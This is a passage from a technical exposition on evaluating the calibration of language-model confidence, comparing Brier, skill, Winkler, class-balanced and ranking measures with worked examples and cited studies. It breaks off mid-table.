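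Assel and colleagues prefer net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly treated minus c/(1 − c) times the share treated unnecessarily, where c is the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. When c is 5%, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the specific one 0.098, compared with 0.158 for operating on everyone and 0 for operating on nobody. They object to using the Brier score to decide which test doctors should adopt, but say they are not making a general case against it and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

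Flores, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, defend proper scores against this argument. They show that net benefit at threshold c equals the base rate minus D/(1 − c), where D is the decision cost, so the two measures rank tests in the same order at any single threshold. The Brier score ranks them differently because it also counts thresholds no doctor would use, such as operating only when the risk exceeds 80%.

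Their solution is to average only over a plausible range of thresholds, from l to u. To calculate this, a tester clips both the confidences and the outcomes to that range:

restricted Brier score = [mean of (o − clipped p)² − mean of (o − clipped o)²] / (u − l)

The second mean is the score that perfect confidence would get after the same clipping. The logarithmic version works the same way. Clipping a logarithmic score at 1% amounts to ignoring thresholds below 1% and above 99%, so choosing the limit means judging which decisions matter.

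Flores and colleagues repeated Assel and colleagues' simulation with a million samples. For thresholds between 5% and 20%, the restricted score is 0.12 for the sensitive test and 0.18 for the specific one, which reverses the order given by the ordinary Brier score. Some other rows of their table look wrong. The model labelled "well calibrated" has an ordinary Brier score of 0.17, worse than the 0.15 of the model that underestimates risk. Both models use the same information, so the calibrated one should score better. The scores for the two tests follow directly from the tests' error rates and do not depend on these models.

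Their second example involves an event about as rare as a correct answer on a very hard test. Guidelines recommend a preventive drug for women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, but they disagree on whether that threshold is 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues adjusted one statistical model to perform well around 2%. The adjusted model had a worse ordinary Brier score than the unadjusted one (0.042 compared with 0.026), but a better restricted score over the range from 1.66% to 3% (0.00055 compared with 0.00066).

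In the invented test, with thresholds restricted to between 2% and 20%, "calibrated and informed" scores 0.031, "overconfident and informed" 0.070, "always 5%" 0.084 and "always 0%" 0.089. Both informed forecasters now beat both constant ones. But over the range from 40% to 70%, "overconfident and informed" would come last, so a tester should choose the range to suit the intended use before looking at the scores.

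## Comparing a score with a constant forecast

Restricting the thresholds works when a tester knows how people will use the confidence. For a general-purpose figure, the tester can keep the ordinary Brier score and compare it with a(1 − a), the score of the best constant forecast. The Brier skill score is the share of the constant forecast's score that a model's confidence removes:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (a(1 − a))

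A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the constant forecast has a skill of 0, and anything worse than the constant forecast has a negative skill. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls the constant forecast "lazy" and describes improvement over it as what matters in practice.

In Murphy's decomposition, the skill score is resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. It is positive when a model gains more by separating its right answers from its wrong ones than it loses through miscalibration.

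| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier skill score | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0500 | −0.05 | infinite |
| Always 5% | 0.0475 | 0 | 1 |
| Calibrated and informed | 0.0339 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Overconfident and informed | 0.0500 | −0.05 | 1.02 |

All four forecasters are scored on the same answers, so the skill score ranks them as the Brier score does, and "always 0%" and "overconfident and informed" still tie. The skill score is more useful when accuracies differ. The stronger model described earlier got half of the 1,000 questions right. Its Brier score of 0.16 is worse than those of all four forecasters, but its skill score of 0.36 is better. On the trivia questions, DeepSeek's stated confidence has a skill score of 0.49 and its P(True) has −0.60. In the 100-conjecture study, the model's skill score was about −2.8.

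*FutureSim* (2026), a test of agents that forecast world events, defines "Brier skill score" differently, as 1 minus the sum of the squared errors on a question. An agent that gives 55% to the eventual Super Bowl winner and 25% and 10% to two other teams scores 0.725. An agent that abstains scores 0, so a score of 0 does not depend on a base rate.

### Normalized entropy

The last column of the table makes the same comparison with the logarithmic score. Normalized entropy is a forecaster's logarithmic score divided by the score of the best constant forecast, which equals the entropy of the outcome. Lower is better, and the best constant forecast scores 1.

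Companies that sell online advertising use normalized entropy to assess predictions of ad clicks. Clicks are rare. Always predicting the average click rate gives a logarithmic score of 0.056 if 1% of displays lead to a click and 0.098 if 2% do. The normalized entropy is 1 in both cases.

Subtracting normalized entropy from 1 gives a logarithmic skill score, which is 0.38 for "calibrated and informed". When the probabilities come from a statistical model fitted to the data, the score is called McFadden's pseudo-R². Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, use it to compare different ways for a language model to rate its own answers. They first fit a curve that converts the ratings into probabilities. This removes much of the miscalibration, so their figures mainly reflect how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

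### Winkler's score

In 1994 Robert Winkler proposed another way to make scores comparable across base rates. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, apply it to language models of different accuracy. Let c be the model's accuracy and p the confidence in one of its answers. The answer scores

[(1 − c)² − (1 − p)²] / D if it is correct
[c² − p²] / D if it is wrong

where D is c² if p is at most c, and (1 − c)² if p is greater than c. The top line of each fraction is the constant forecast's squared error minus the model's. Averaged over all questions, the score is 1 for perfect confidence and 0 for a constant forecast of c, as with the Brier skill score.

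The two scores can differ greatly in between. On Winkler's score, "calibrated and informed" gets 0.56, "overconfident and informed" gets −0.003, and "always 0%" gets −1, as it would at any accuracy. The last two therefore no longer tie.

The difference comes from D. At 5% accuracy, D is 0.0025 for confidences up to 5% and 0.9025 for higher ones, so the same difference in squared error counts 361 times as much below 5% as above it. 95% of the weight falls on decision thresholds below 5%. This weighting suits the mathematician who would check any proof with a 2% chance of being correct, but it makes the score very lenient towards overconfidence on hard tests. A model that gave every answer 60% confidence would have a Brier skill score of −6.4 but a Winkler score of only −0.34.

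In PredictaBoard, the confidence comes from assessors, separate programs that predict from a question's text whether a language model will answer it correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 assessors for each of 41 language models on part of MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, and tested them on another part. Most of the assessors did about as well as a constant forecast, and the best had Winkler scores near 0.15.

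For language models with low accuracy, the assessors could not score above zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect that these assessors learned accidental patterns in the training questions, because more detailed representations of the text made their scores worse. Winkler's weights may also have contributed. At 10% accuracy, a correct answer with 0% confidence scores −19, which cancels the points from 19 wrong answers with the same confidence. An assessor that sorts questions fairly well can therefore score below zero if some of its predictions are too low. The weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they do not affect AUROC, and the assessors with a high AUROC also all belonged to accurate models.

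### Code summaries and prediction markets

A study of code summaries shows how much the ranking can change when accuracies differ. Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, had three language models write short descriptions of 5,000 pieces of Java code and 5,000 of Python. They counted a description as correct if its similarity to a programmer's description, measured automatically, reached a cutoff. They chose the cutoff using human ratings of 210 other examples. A model's confidence in its description was the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the description's tokens.

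They then rescaled the confidence with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to answers whose correctness is known. To test the curve fairly, they always scored it on different software projects from the ones they used to fit it.

| Language and model | Correct | Brier score, raw | Skill, raw | Brier score, rescaled | Skill, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, CodeLlama | 26% | 0.27 | −0.40 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
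| Java, DeepSeek-Coder | 23% | 0.27 | −0.53 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Java, GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0.39 | −1.52 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Python, CodeLlama | 23% | 0.25 | −0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Python, DeepSeek-Coder | 20% | 0.26 | −0.65 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Python, GPT-3.5 | 13% | 0.57 | −3.94 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

After rescaling, GPT-3.5 on Python has the best Brier score and the lowest skill. Only 13% of its descriptions were correct, so a constant forecast of 13% would have scored about 0.113. CodeLlama on Java has the worst Brier score, at 0.17, but its skill is more than three times that of GPT-3.5 on Python.

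Rescaling barely changes the order of the answers, so the jump in skill from −3.94 to 0.03 comes almost entirely from better calibration. The rescaled score has a modest ability to tell good descriptions from bad ones. Virk and colleagues call a skill of 0.11 very high, and mention that the German weather service regards 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. But achievable skill depends on how predictable the events are, so a standard from weather forecasting may not apply to code.

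Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used skill scores in KalshiBench, a test built from questions on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on future events. Five models answered yes or no to 300 questions and gave a probability that the outcome would be yes. The outcome was yes for 40% of the questions, so a constant forecast of 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.24. This forecast uses the frequency of "yes" instead of the model's accuracy because the test is about predicting events. Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of 0.057. The other four models scored between −0.407 and −0.799, which Nel describes as worse than uninformed guessing.

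Some of these negative scores may have arisen because models misunderstood what the probability referred to. GPT-5.2, which had the lowest skill, gave a figure below 50% on only one question. Its accuracy was 65.3%, but would have been about 40% if it had answered yes whenever its figure was above 50%. It apparently often answered no and then gave its confidence in that answer, which the scoring treated as the probability of yes. Judging by the error rates Nel reports at different confidence levels, scoring the same figures against whether its answers were correct would give a skill of roughly −0.1. Claude Opus 4.5 gave many figures below 50%, as the instructions required, so its lead may be partly due to how it interpreted the instructions.

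### Three models on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, with the much larger GLM-5.2 on TBLite, a set of 100 tasks that require typing commands into a terminal. Before starting a task, each model estimated its chance of success five times from the description. The researchers took the average of the five estimates as the model's confidence and scored it against the results of repeated attempts.

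They report Brier scores but not skill scores. The last two columns below are calculated from their rounded figures, so they are approximate.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean overconfidence | Brier score | Best constant forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.198 | −0.06 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.247 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.244 | −0.64 |

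The models rank in the same order on both scores, but a constant forecast would have beaten all three, though it would have beaten GLM-5.2 only narrowly. Most of the shortfall comes from general overconfidence. Subtracting a model's mean overconfidence from all its estimates would lower its Brier score by the square of that amount. The three scores would then be about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, close to those of the constant forecasts. The estimates could still contain some information about which tasks a model can do, if they are too spread out as well as too high.

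The tasks certainly differed in difficulty for Qwen3.5-9B, which never solved 15 of the 100 in repeated attempts. A forecaster who knew only which 15 these were, and gave them a 0% chance of success and the others 49%, would have had a skill of about 0.13.

### Limits of the comparison

The constant forecast in these examples has an unfair advantage because the tester computes it from the answers after the test. A model given one question at a time doesn't have access to its overall accuracy. This matters most on unfamiliar tests. When Pacchiardi and colleagues tried their assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, which wasn't used in training, the scores were worse, especially for calibration. To match the constant forecast, an assessor would have had to predict the language model's overall accuracy on those unfamiliar tasks.

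The skill score is also no longer proper when the reference is computed from the test answers. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Over many such tests, leaving out those with no correct answers, where the skill score is undefined, the model would get the best average skill by reporting about 4% instead of 5%. This happens because the number of correct answers varies by chance, and tests with fewer correct answers have a smaller a(1 − a), so they count for more in the average. The problem affects averages over several tests and rewards in training, but not comparisons of confidence methods on one set of answers, because those methods all have the same reference.

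Fixing the reference in advance avoids both problems. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions with four options, compares Brier scores with 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with 25% confidence. It scores refusals as if they were such guesses, because leaving them out would favour models that refuse hard questions most often. But a fixed reference doesn't adjust to the model's accuracy, so a model that is right 90% of the time can beat 0.1875 by giving every answer 90% confidence, which scores 0.09. A better reference might be a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy on a separate set of similar questions.

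When nearly every answer is wrong, the skill score is also unstable, because a(1 − a) is small. Suppose a model gets two of 100 questions right. Giving one wrong answer 90% confidence instead of 0% raises the Brier score by 0.0081, which lowers the skill by 0.41. If the model had got half the questions right, the same mistake would have lowered its skill by only 0.03.

Dividing by a(1 − a) does not fully remove the effect of accuracy either. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) proves that the Brier score changes linearly with accuracy if the distributions of a model's confidence on right answers and on wrong answers stay the same. The reference a(1 − a) follows a curve, so the skill changes too. If "overconfident and informed" kept the same two distributions, its skill would be 0.45 at 50% accuracy, −0.05 at 5% and −1.25 at 2%.

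If a model has the same 5% chance of answering each question correctly, the highest skill it can expect before answering is zero. More generally, the chance variation that Yang and colleagues calculated limits the skill a model can expect before answering to the variance of its success rates across questions, divided by a(1 − a). If the success rates in the invented test are 40% and 1.11%, this limit is 0.29, which "calibrated and informed" already reaches.

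### Reporting reliability and resolution separately

A skill near zero can mean that a model barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones, or that it separates them well but is badly calibrated. Testers can distinguish these cases by reporting reliability and resolution separately. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do this for 12 models on 38 tasks, which they divide into a standard and a hard group. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other aspects such as its ability, its effort and how pleasant the task was. The researchers rescaled each set of ratings to run from 0 to 1 and reversed the effort ratings, assuming that high effort goes with a lower chance of success. They left out the uncertainty term because it is the same for every set of ratings of the same answers.

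The table gives their results for five of the models on the hard tasks. Lower reliability and higher resolution are better.

| Model | Confidence: reliability | Confidence: resolution | Effort: reliability | Effort: resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.117 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
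| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.248 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 3 4B Instruct | 0.404 | 0.009 | 0.053 | 0.028 |

Confidence does worse than a constant forecast for all 12 models because its reliability penalty is larger than its resolution, although for Claude the difference is only 0.001. Effort does better than the constant forecast for seven of the 12, and it has a higher resolution than confidence for every model.

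The results for resolution are stronger evidence than those for reliability. A rating of 8 out of 10 is not a stated probability, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the converted ratings only as substitutes for one. After conversion, 8 out of 10 becomes 78% for confidence but 22% for effort, and the lower figure is likely to look better calibrated on tasks that a model usually fails. The conversion matters much less for resolution, which depends on how the ratings sort the answers. Reporting the two measures separately also makes the pleasantness ratings easier to interpret, since Gemini's have a reliability penalty of 0.036, much lower than for confidence, but a resolution of only 0.003. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say such ratings are well calibrated because they stay near the middle of the scale.

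When a test mixes easy and hard tasks, a forecaster may achieve high resolution without being able to tell which questions within a task are harder. Across the paper's nine groups of hard questions, GPT-5.2 mini's accuracy ranged from 8.7% on science questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* to 74.0% on questions about cause and effect. A forecaster who gave every question the average accuracy for its group would have a resolution of about 0.074 and a skill of 0.31. That resolution is slightly higher than that of the model's effort ratings on the hard tasks, even though the forecaster cannot tell any two questions in the same group apart. To test whether a model can do so, a tester can compare its forecasts with a separate constant forecast for each group.

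## Giving correct and incorrect answers equal weight

The skill score changes what a tester compares the Brier score with, but not how the Brier score weights the answers. At 5% accuracy, wrong answers still have 95% of the weight. To make the few correct answers count for as much as the many incorrect ones, a tester can work out the mean squared error on each kind of answer and average the two:

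class-balanced Brier score = ½ × (mean squared error on correct answers) + ½ × (mean squared error on incorrect answers)

| Forecaster | Error on correct answers | Error on incorrect answers | Class-balanced Brier score | Ordinary Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.0500 |
| Always 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 | 0.453 | 0.0475 |
| Calibrated and informed | 0.484 | 0.010 | 0.247 | 0.0339 |
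| Overconfident and informed | 0.234 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.0500 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.2500 |

With equal weighting, "always 0%" no longer ties with "overconfident and informed", and both informed forecasters beat every constant one. The best constant forecast is 50% whatever the model's accuracy, and it always scores 0.25. That makes 0.25 a fixed benchmark, unlike a(1 − a), which changes with the accuracy a.

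But the score also rates "overconfident and informed" much better than "calibrated and informed", although both pick out the same 100 answers and only the calibrated one gives them the right probability. "Calibrated and informed" scores only slightly better than "always 50%", which overstates the model's accuracy tenfold.

### Why inflated confidence scores better

Let q again be the true probability that an answer is correct and p the confidence the model reports. The correct answers make up a share a of the test and get half the weight, so each one counts in proportion to 1/a. Each incorrect answer counts in proportion to 1/(1 − a). Leaving out the factor of ½, the expected penalty is

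(q/a)(1 − p)² + ((1 − q)/(1 − a))p²

This is lowest when

p = (q/a) / (q/a + (1 − q)/(1 − a))

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of the best report are the true odds multiplied by (1 − a)/a, which is 19 at 5% accuracy. A true probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, which become 38 to 3, or about 93%. A true probability of 1.11% becomes about 18%, and one of 5% becomes 50%.

A forecaster who gave 93% to the 100 picked answers and 18% to the rest would have a class-balanced score of 0.112, the best possible with this grouping. Its ordinary Brier score would be 0.086, nearly twice that of "always 5%". "Overconfident and informed" does well on the class-balanced score because its forecasts of 70% and 10% are closer than the true probabilities are to these inflated figures.

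The inflated figures would be accurate on a different test. Suppose the tester included 19 copies of each of the 50 correct answers, giving 950 correct answers and 950 incorrect ones. The picked group would then contain 760 correct answers and 60 incorrect ones, so 93% of its answers would be correct. In the other group, 190 of 1,080 answers, or 18%, would be correct. The class-balanced score is the ordinary Brier score on this enlarged test, so it is proper for a population in which half the answers are correct, but not for the one the model was tested on.

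*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that a proper score is no longer proper if a tester multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome. The best forecast is then the true distribution reweighted in the same way. The extreme case is to evaluate forecasts only when a rare event has happened. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster knew the mean of the distribution behind each observation, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to that mean. Over all 10,000 observations, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On roughly the largest 5% of observations, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist appeared to be better. The equivalent in a self-knowledge test would be to score only the correct answers, and a model could then get a perfect score by always giving 100% confidence.

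An improper score can also penalize extra knowledge. *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) points out that a proper score preserves dominance: if one forecaster is at least as useful as another for every decision, its expected score is at least as good. The class-balanced score does not guarantee this. Suppose a forecaster gives 85% to 40 answers, of which 34 are correct, and 1.67% to the other 960, of which 16 are correct. A better-informed forecaster splits the 40 into 20 answers that are all correct, which it gives 100%, and 20 of which 14 are correct, which it gives 70%. It treats the other 960 the same way. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The extra information improves the ordinary Brier score from 0.0208 to 0.0199 but worsens the class-balanced score from 0.165 to 0.169.

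Some weighted scores stay proper, including those in the previous sections, which weight decision thresholds instead of outcomes. *Weighted Brier Score* does the same to reflect clinical usefulness. At each threshold, the true probability leads to the best decision on average, so it also gives the best weighted total. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) notes that a proper weighted score and its unweighted version both favour the true distribution, though they may rank two imperfect forecasts differently. This happened when the restricted Brier score ranked "overconfident and informed" above "always 5%". According to *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016), such scores can identify a forecast that is good in the region of interest even if it is poor elsewhere.

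### Adjusting the confidence before scoring

A tester who wants to know how a model would do on a balanced test can apply the odds formula to every confidence before computing the class-balanced score. A model that honestly reports 40% is then scored as if it had reported 93%, so it doesn't have to exaggerate. The score is proper if the tester fixes *a* in advance.

| Forecaster | Class-balanced score, unadjusted | Class-balanced score, adjusted |
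|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always 5% | 0.453 | 0.250 |
| Calibrated and informed | 0.247 | 0.112 |
| Overconfident and informed | 0.137 | 0.256 |

"Calibrated and informed" now comes first, and "overconfident and informed" falls slightly behind "always 5%". The 10% that "overconfident and informed" assigns to the 900 other answers becomes 68% after the adjustment, although only 18% of those answers would be correct on the balanced test.

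The adjusted score puts nearly three-quarters of its weight on decision thresholds below 5%, so, like Winkler's score, it suits the mathematician with proofs to check. But the mathematician can account for how bad it would be to miss a correct proof by choosing a low threshold, and doesn't need the model to overstate its chances of being right.

The adjustment assumes that making right answers more common would not change how right or wrong answers look to the forecaster. This can be reasonable in medicine, where a disease may have the same symptoms whether it affects 5% or 50% of patients. It is less convincing for language models. A model that gets half its answers right is usually a better model or has been given easier questions, and either could change how confident it is.

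Choosing a population with exactly half of each outcome is also somewhat arbitrary. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) instead averages a version of the logarithmic score over the range of class balances that doctors might plausibly encounter. Someone testing language models could similarly average over the range of accuracies they expect in use.

### Reporting the two errors separately

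The tester can also report the two errors separately instead of averaging them. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012) did this in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* and found that classifiers trained on unbalanced data systematically underestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. An overall score can hide this underestimation.

The pair of errors ranks one forecaster above another only if the first does better on both. Among the original four, any forecaster that does better than another on the correct answers does worse on the incorrect ones, so a tester has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

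The two errors are also the ends of the straight line in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, which shows how the Brier score changes when only accuracy changes. The class-balanced score is the value on that line at 50% accuracy. The lines for the two informed forecasters cross at about 11% accuracy, so "overconfident and informed" would have the better ordinary score at any higher accuracy. However, "calibrated and informed" would be underconfident at those accuracies, and a forecaster that tracked its results would have raised its probabilities.

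Neither error means much by itself. "Always 100%" has no error on correct answers, and low confidence in the correct answers need not be a mistake. "Calibrated and informed" gives the 50 correct answers an average confidence of only 32%, because it cannot tell them apart from the wrong answers in the same groups. For any calibrated forecaster, this average equals

a + resolution/a

which is 0.05 + 0.272 here. It reaches 100% only when the forecaster separates right from wrong answers perfectly. A tester who looked only at confidence in the rare correct answers would therefore find that even perfectly calibrated forecasters underestimate them.

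### A balanced score for models that are mostly right

In *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) developed a balanced score for the opposite situation, in which nearly all answers are correct. They trained small and large language models to sort texts into categories and compared them with logistic regression, which they describe as well calibrated. The language models were more accurate but markedly overconfident. Yet by ECE and the Brier score, they sometimes appeared better calibrated than logistic regression. Fonseca and colleagues argue that the many correct predictions hid severe miscalibration on the errors.

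Their Balanced Brier Score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect predictions within groups of similar confidence. With this score, both small and large language models look much worse calibrated than with the usual measures. The calibration curves, which plot the share correct against confidence, also show poor calibration.

The argument is correct that a few errors have little influence on the Brier score, just as a few correct answers have little influence on it when the test is hard. But high confidence on errors is not necessarily miscalibration. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives 95% confidence to every error. Its flaw is that its confidence doesn't distinguish wrong predictions from right ones.

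Balancing over the whole test would therefore make accurate models look badly calibrated even when they are not. The classifier just described would have a class-balanced score of 0.453, while one that is right 80% of the time and always gives 80% would score 0.34. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their ordinary Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.16. The same effect could favour logistic regression over a more accurate language model.

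Balancing within groups could cause a different problem, depending on the formula. If correct and incorrect predictions each received half the weight inside every group, a group with confidence c would score

½(1 − c)² + ½c²

regardless of how many of its predictions were correct. A group at 90% confidence would score 0.41 whether 90% or 50% of its predictions were right. A score defined this way would measure only how far the confidence was from 50%, so it couldn't detect miscalibration at all.

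The calibration curves are better evidence that the language models were overconfident, because they group predictions by confidence instead of by outcome. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, grouping by forecast avoids the distortion.

### Weights in training

Developers can also use class weights while training a model. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to break long answers into factual claims and give a confidence for each. In one experiment, they rewarded both accuracy and calibration, giving each claim one point if it was correct and up to another point for its confidence, reduced by the Brier penalty. They also subtracted a fixed penalty per claim to discourage the model from adding weak ones.

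As training went on, correct claims increasingly outnumbered incorrect ones, and about 95% of the model's confidence figures rose above 0.9. Liu and Wang attribute this partly to the imbalance and tried to counter it by weighting the squared errors. The weight for an outcome that occurs n times in the current batch of training examples is

w = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ), with β = 0.999

They then divide the weighted sum of squared errors by the sum of the weights. For small batches, w is close to 1/n, the weight that would balance the classes exactly. In a batch with 90 correct claims and 10 incorrect ones, each incorrect claim counts about 8.7 times as much as a correct one, compared with 9 for exact balance. The value of β keeps the weights from becoming extreme when one outcome is very rare.

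The table shows the results on FactBench, a set of questions chosen because models tend to invent facts when answering them. Accuracy here is the share of claims that are correct.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, ordinary Brier penalty | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint reward, weighted Brier penalty | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
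| Calibration reward only, weighted Brier penalty | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| Calibration from pairs of responses | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |

With the joint reward, weighting slightly improved ECE and the Brier score and left AUROC almost unchanged. The differences are small for averages of three runs. They also fit the odds formula, which raises or lowers every confidence but never changes the order of the answers. So a model that learned the weighted optimum perfectly would have the same AUROC as one that learned the true probabilities. Weighting can improve discrimination only by helping a model learn something it would otherwise have missed, and these results show little sign of that.

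Imbalance also doesn't fully explain the high confidence. If a model gets 84% of its claims right and can't tell which ones, the ordinary Brier penalty is lowest at 84% confidence, so minimizing it wouldn't push confidence above 90%. The weighted penalty would be lowest at about 50%. Weighting probably helped because it lowered confidence that was too high, but a model that fully minimized the weighted penalty would have become badly underconfident.

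Liu and Wang give a second explanation, which the last row of the table supports. Their training method compares whole responses to the same prompt. The responses make different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect which claims are correct rather than whether the confidence is appropriate. They therefore made pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidence figures, and trained the model to prefer the version whose confidence fitted the facts. AUROC rose to 0.648, although ECE and the Brier score were worse than with the weighted penalty. Further training for accuracy then raised AUROC to 0.667.

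The bias that weighting introduces matters less in training than in evaluation, because a developer can correct it afterwards. If a model has learned the class-balanced optimum at 5% accuracy, dividing its odds by 19 turns a confidence of 93% back into 40%. Real models rarely learn the optimum exactly, so developers usually fit a correction to data with the original balance. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines this correction for classifiers whose developers discarded some of the common cases before training. It finds that the raw predictions are severely biased and that Platt scaling has limitations in correcting them. When a tester uses a class-balanced score to choose between models, no later step corrects the ranking, so the tester chooses the overconfident model.

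Liu and Wang used the weights only in training. They evaluated their models with ECE, the ordinary Brier score and AUROC, and relied most on AUROC because a constant forecast can do well on the other two. On a set of requests for biographies, the original model had a better Brier score than their final one (0.239 compared with 0.268), which they attributed mainly to the original's lower accuracy and uniformly low confidence. But the original's accuracy was 45.7%, and at that accuracy the best constant forecast scores 0.248, almost the worst it can score at any accuracy. Low accuracy therefore gave the original model no advantage, and its AUROC was also better (0.691 compared with 0.676).

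## Ranking measures and the error from few correct answers

AUROC, the measure Liu and Wang relied on most, depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a model that fails most questions cannot improve its score by lowering every confidence figure. But AUROC compares correct answers with incorrect ones, and a hard test may yield only a handful of correct answers, which leaves a wide margin of error even if the test has many questions.

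### Counting pairs

To compute AUROC, a tester pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. A pair earns one point if the correct answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. AUROC is the average number of points per pair. The invented test has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs, which both informed forecasters divide as follows:

| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Pairs | Points |
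|---|---|---|---|
| Picked | Not picked | 40 × 890 = 35,600 | 35,600 |
| Picked | Picked | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Not picked | Not picked | 10 × 890 = 8,900 | 4,450 |
| Not picked | Picked | 10 × 60 = 600 | 0 |

The total is 41,250 points, and dividing by 47,500 gives an AUROC of 0.868. For "always 0%" and "always 5%", every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

"Calibrated and informed" and "overconfident and informed" get the same AUROC because it depends only on the order of the confidence figures. A forecaster who gave 99% to the picked answers and 98% to the rest would also get 0.868, so testers also need a measure of calibration.

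When a forecaster uses only two levels of confidence, AUROC is ½(1 + h − f), where h is the share of correct answers given the higher level and f is the share of incorrect answers given that level. Here h is 40/50, or 0.8, and f is 60/950, or 0.063. Each share is calculated from only one kind of answer, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of the other. Class imbalance does not affect AUROC in the sense that including 19 copies of each correct answer, which would balance the classes, would leave h, f and AUROC unchanged.

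The practical meaning of 0.868 changes with the model's accuracy. With the same h and f, 11% of the picked answers are correct when the model's accuracy is 1%, 40% when it is 5%, and 93% when it is 50%.

In practice, a change in accuracy also tends to change the distribution of confidence within each class. Suppose the tester adds 1,000 impossible questions to the invented test, and both informed forecasters recognise them and give 0%. Accuracy falls to 2.5%, but AUROC rises to 0.936 because each correct answer now ranks above 1,000 more incorrect ones. The forecasters are no better at sorting the original questions. A high AUROC on a hard test may therefore show only that many of the questions were easy to recognise as too hard to answer.

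### Precision-recall and risk-coverage areas

Two other ranking measures do depend on the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. A precision-recall curve shows, for each confidence threshold, the share of accepted answers that are correct (precision) and the share of all correct answers that the user accepts (recall). Accepting the 100 picked answers gives a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%. Accepting everything gives a precision of 5% and a recall of 100%. The area under the curve averages precision, weighting each step by the recall it adds, so it is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33. A constant forecast gets 0.05, because the chance level for this area equals the model's accuracy.

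A risk-coverage curve shows how a system's error changes as it answers fewer questions, keeping those on which it is most confident. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of cases that the system does not reject, and selective risk as the average loss on those cases, which is typically the error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the area under this curve is the average of the selective risks at evenly spaced levels of coverage. A lower area is better, but even a perfect ranking cannot bring it to zero if the model makes mistakes, because full coverage includes them all. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules, therefore refers to the lowest area achievable for a given model and loss.

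A single confident error can have a large effect on the ordinary risk-coverage area, because selective risk at low coverage is an average over very few answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the accepted errors by the number of all answers, accepted or not. For a model with accuracy a, the area under this generalized curve is

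(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The second term depends only on accuracy and dominates when most answers are wrong. The table compares the measures for the informed forecasters at two accuracies, with the same h and f.

| Measure | 5% accuracy: constant / informed / perfect | 50% accuracy: constant / informed / perfect |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 / 0.868 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.868 / 1 |
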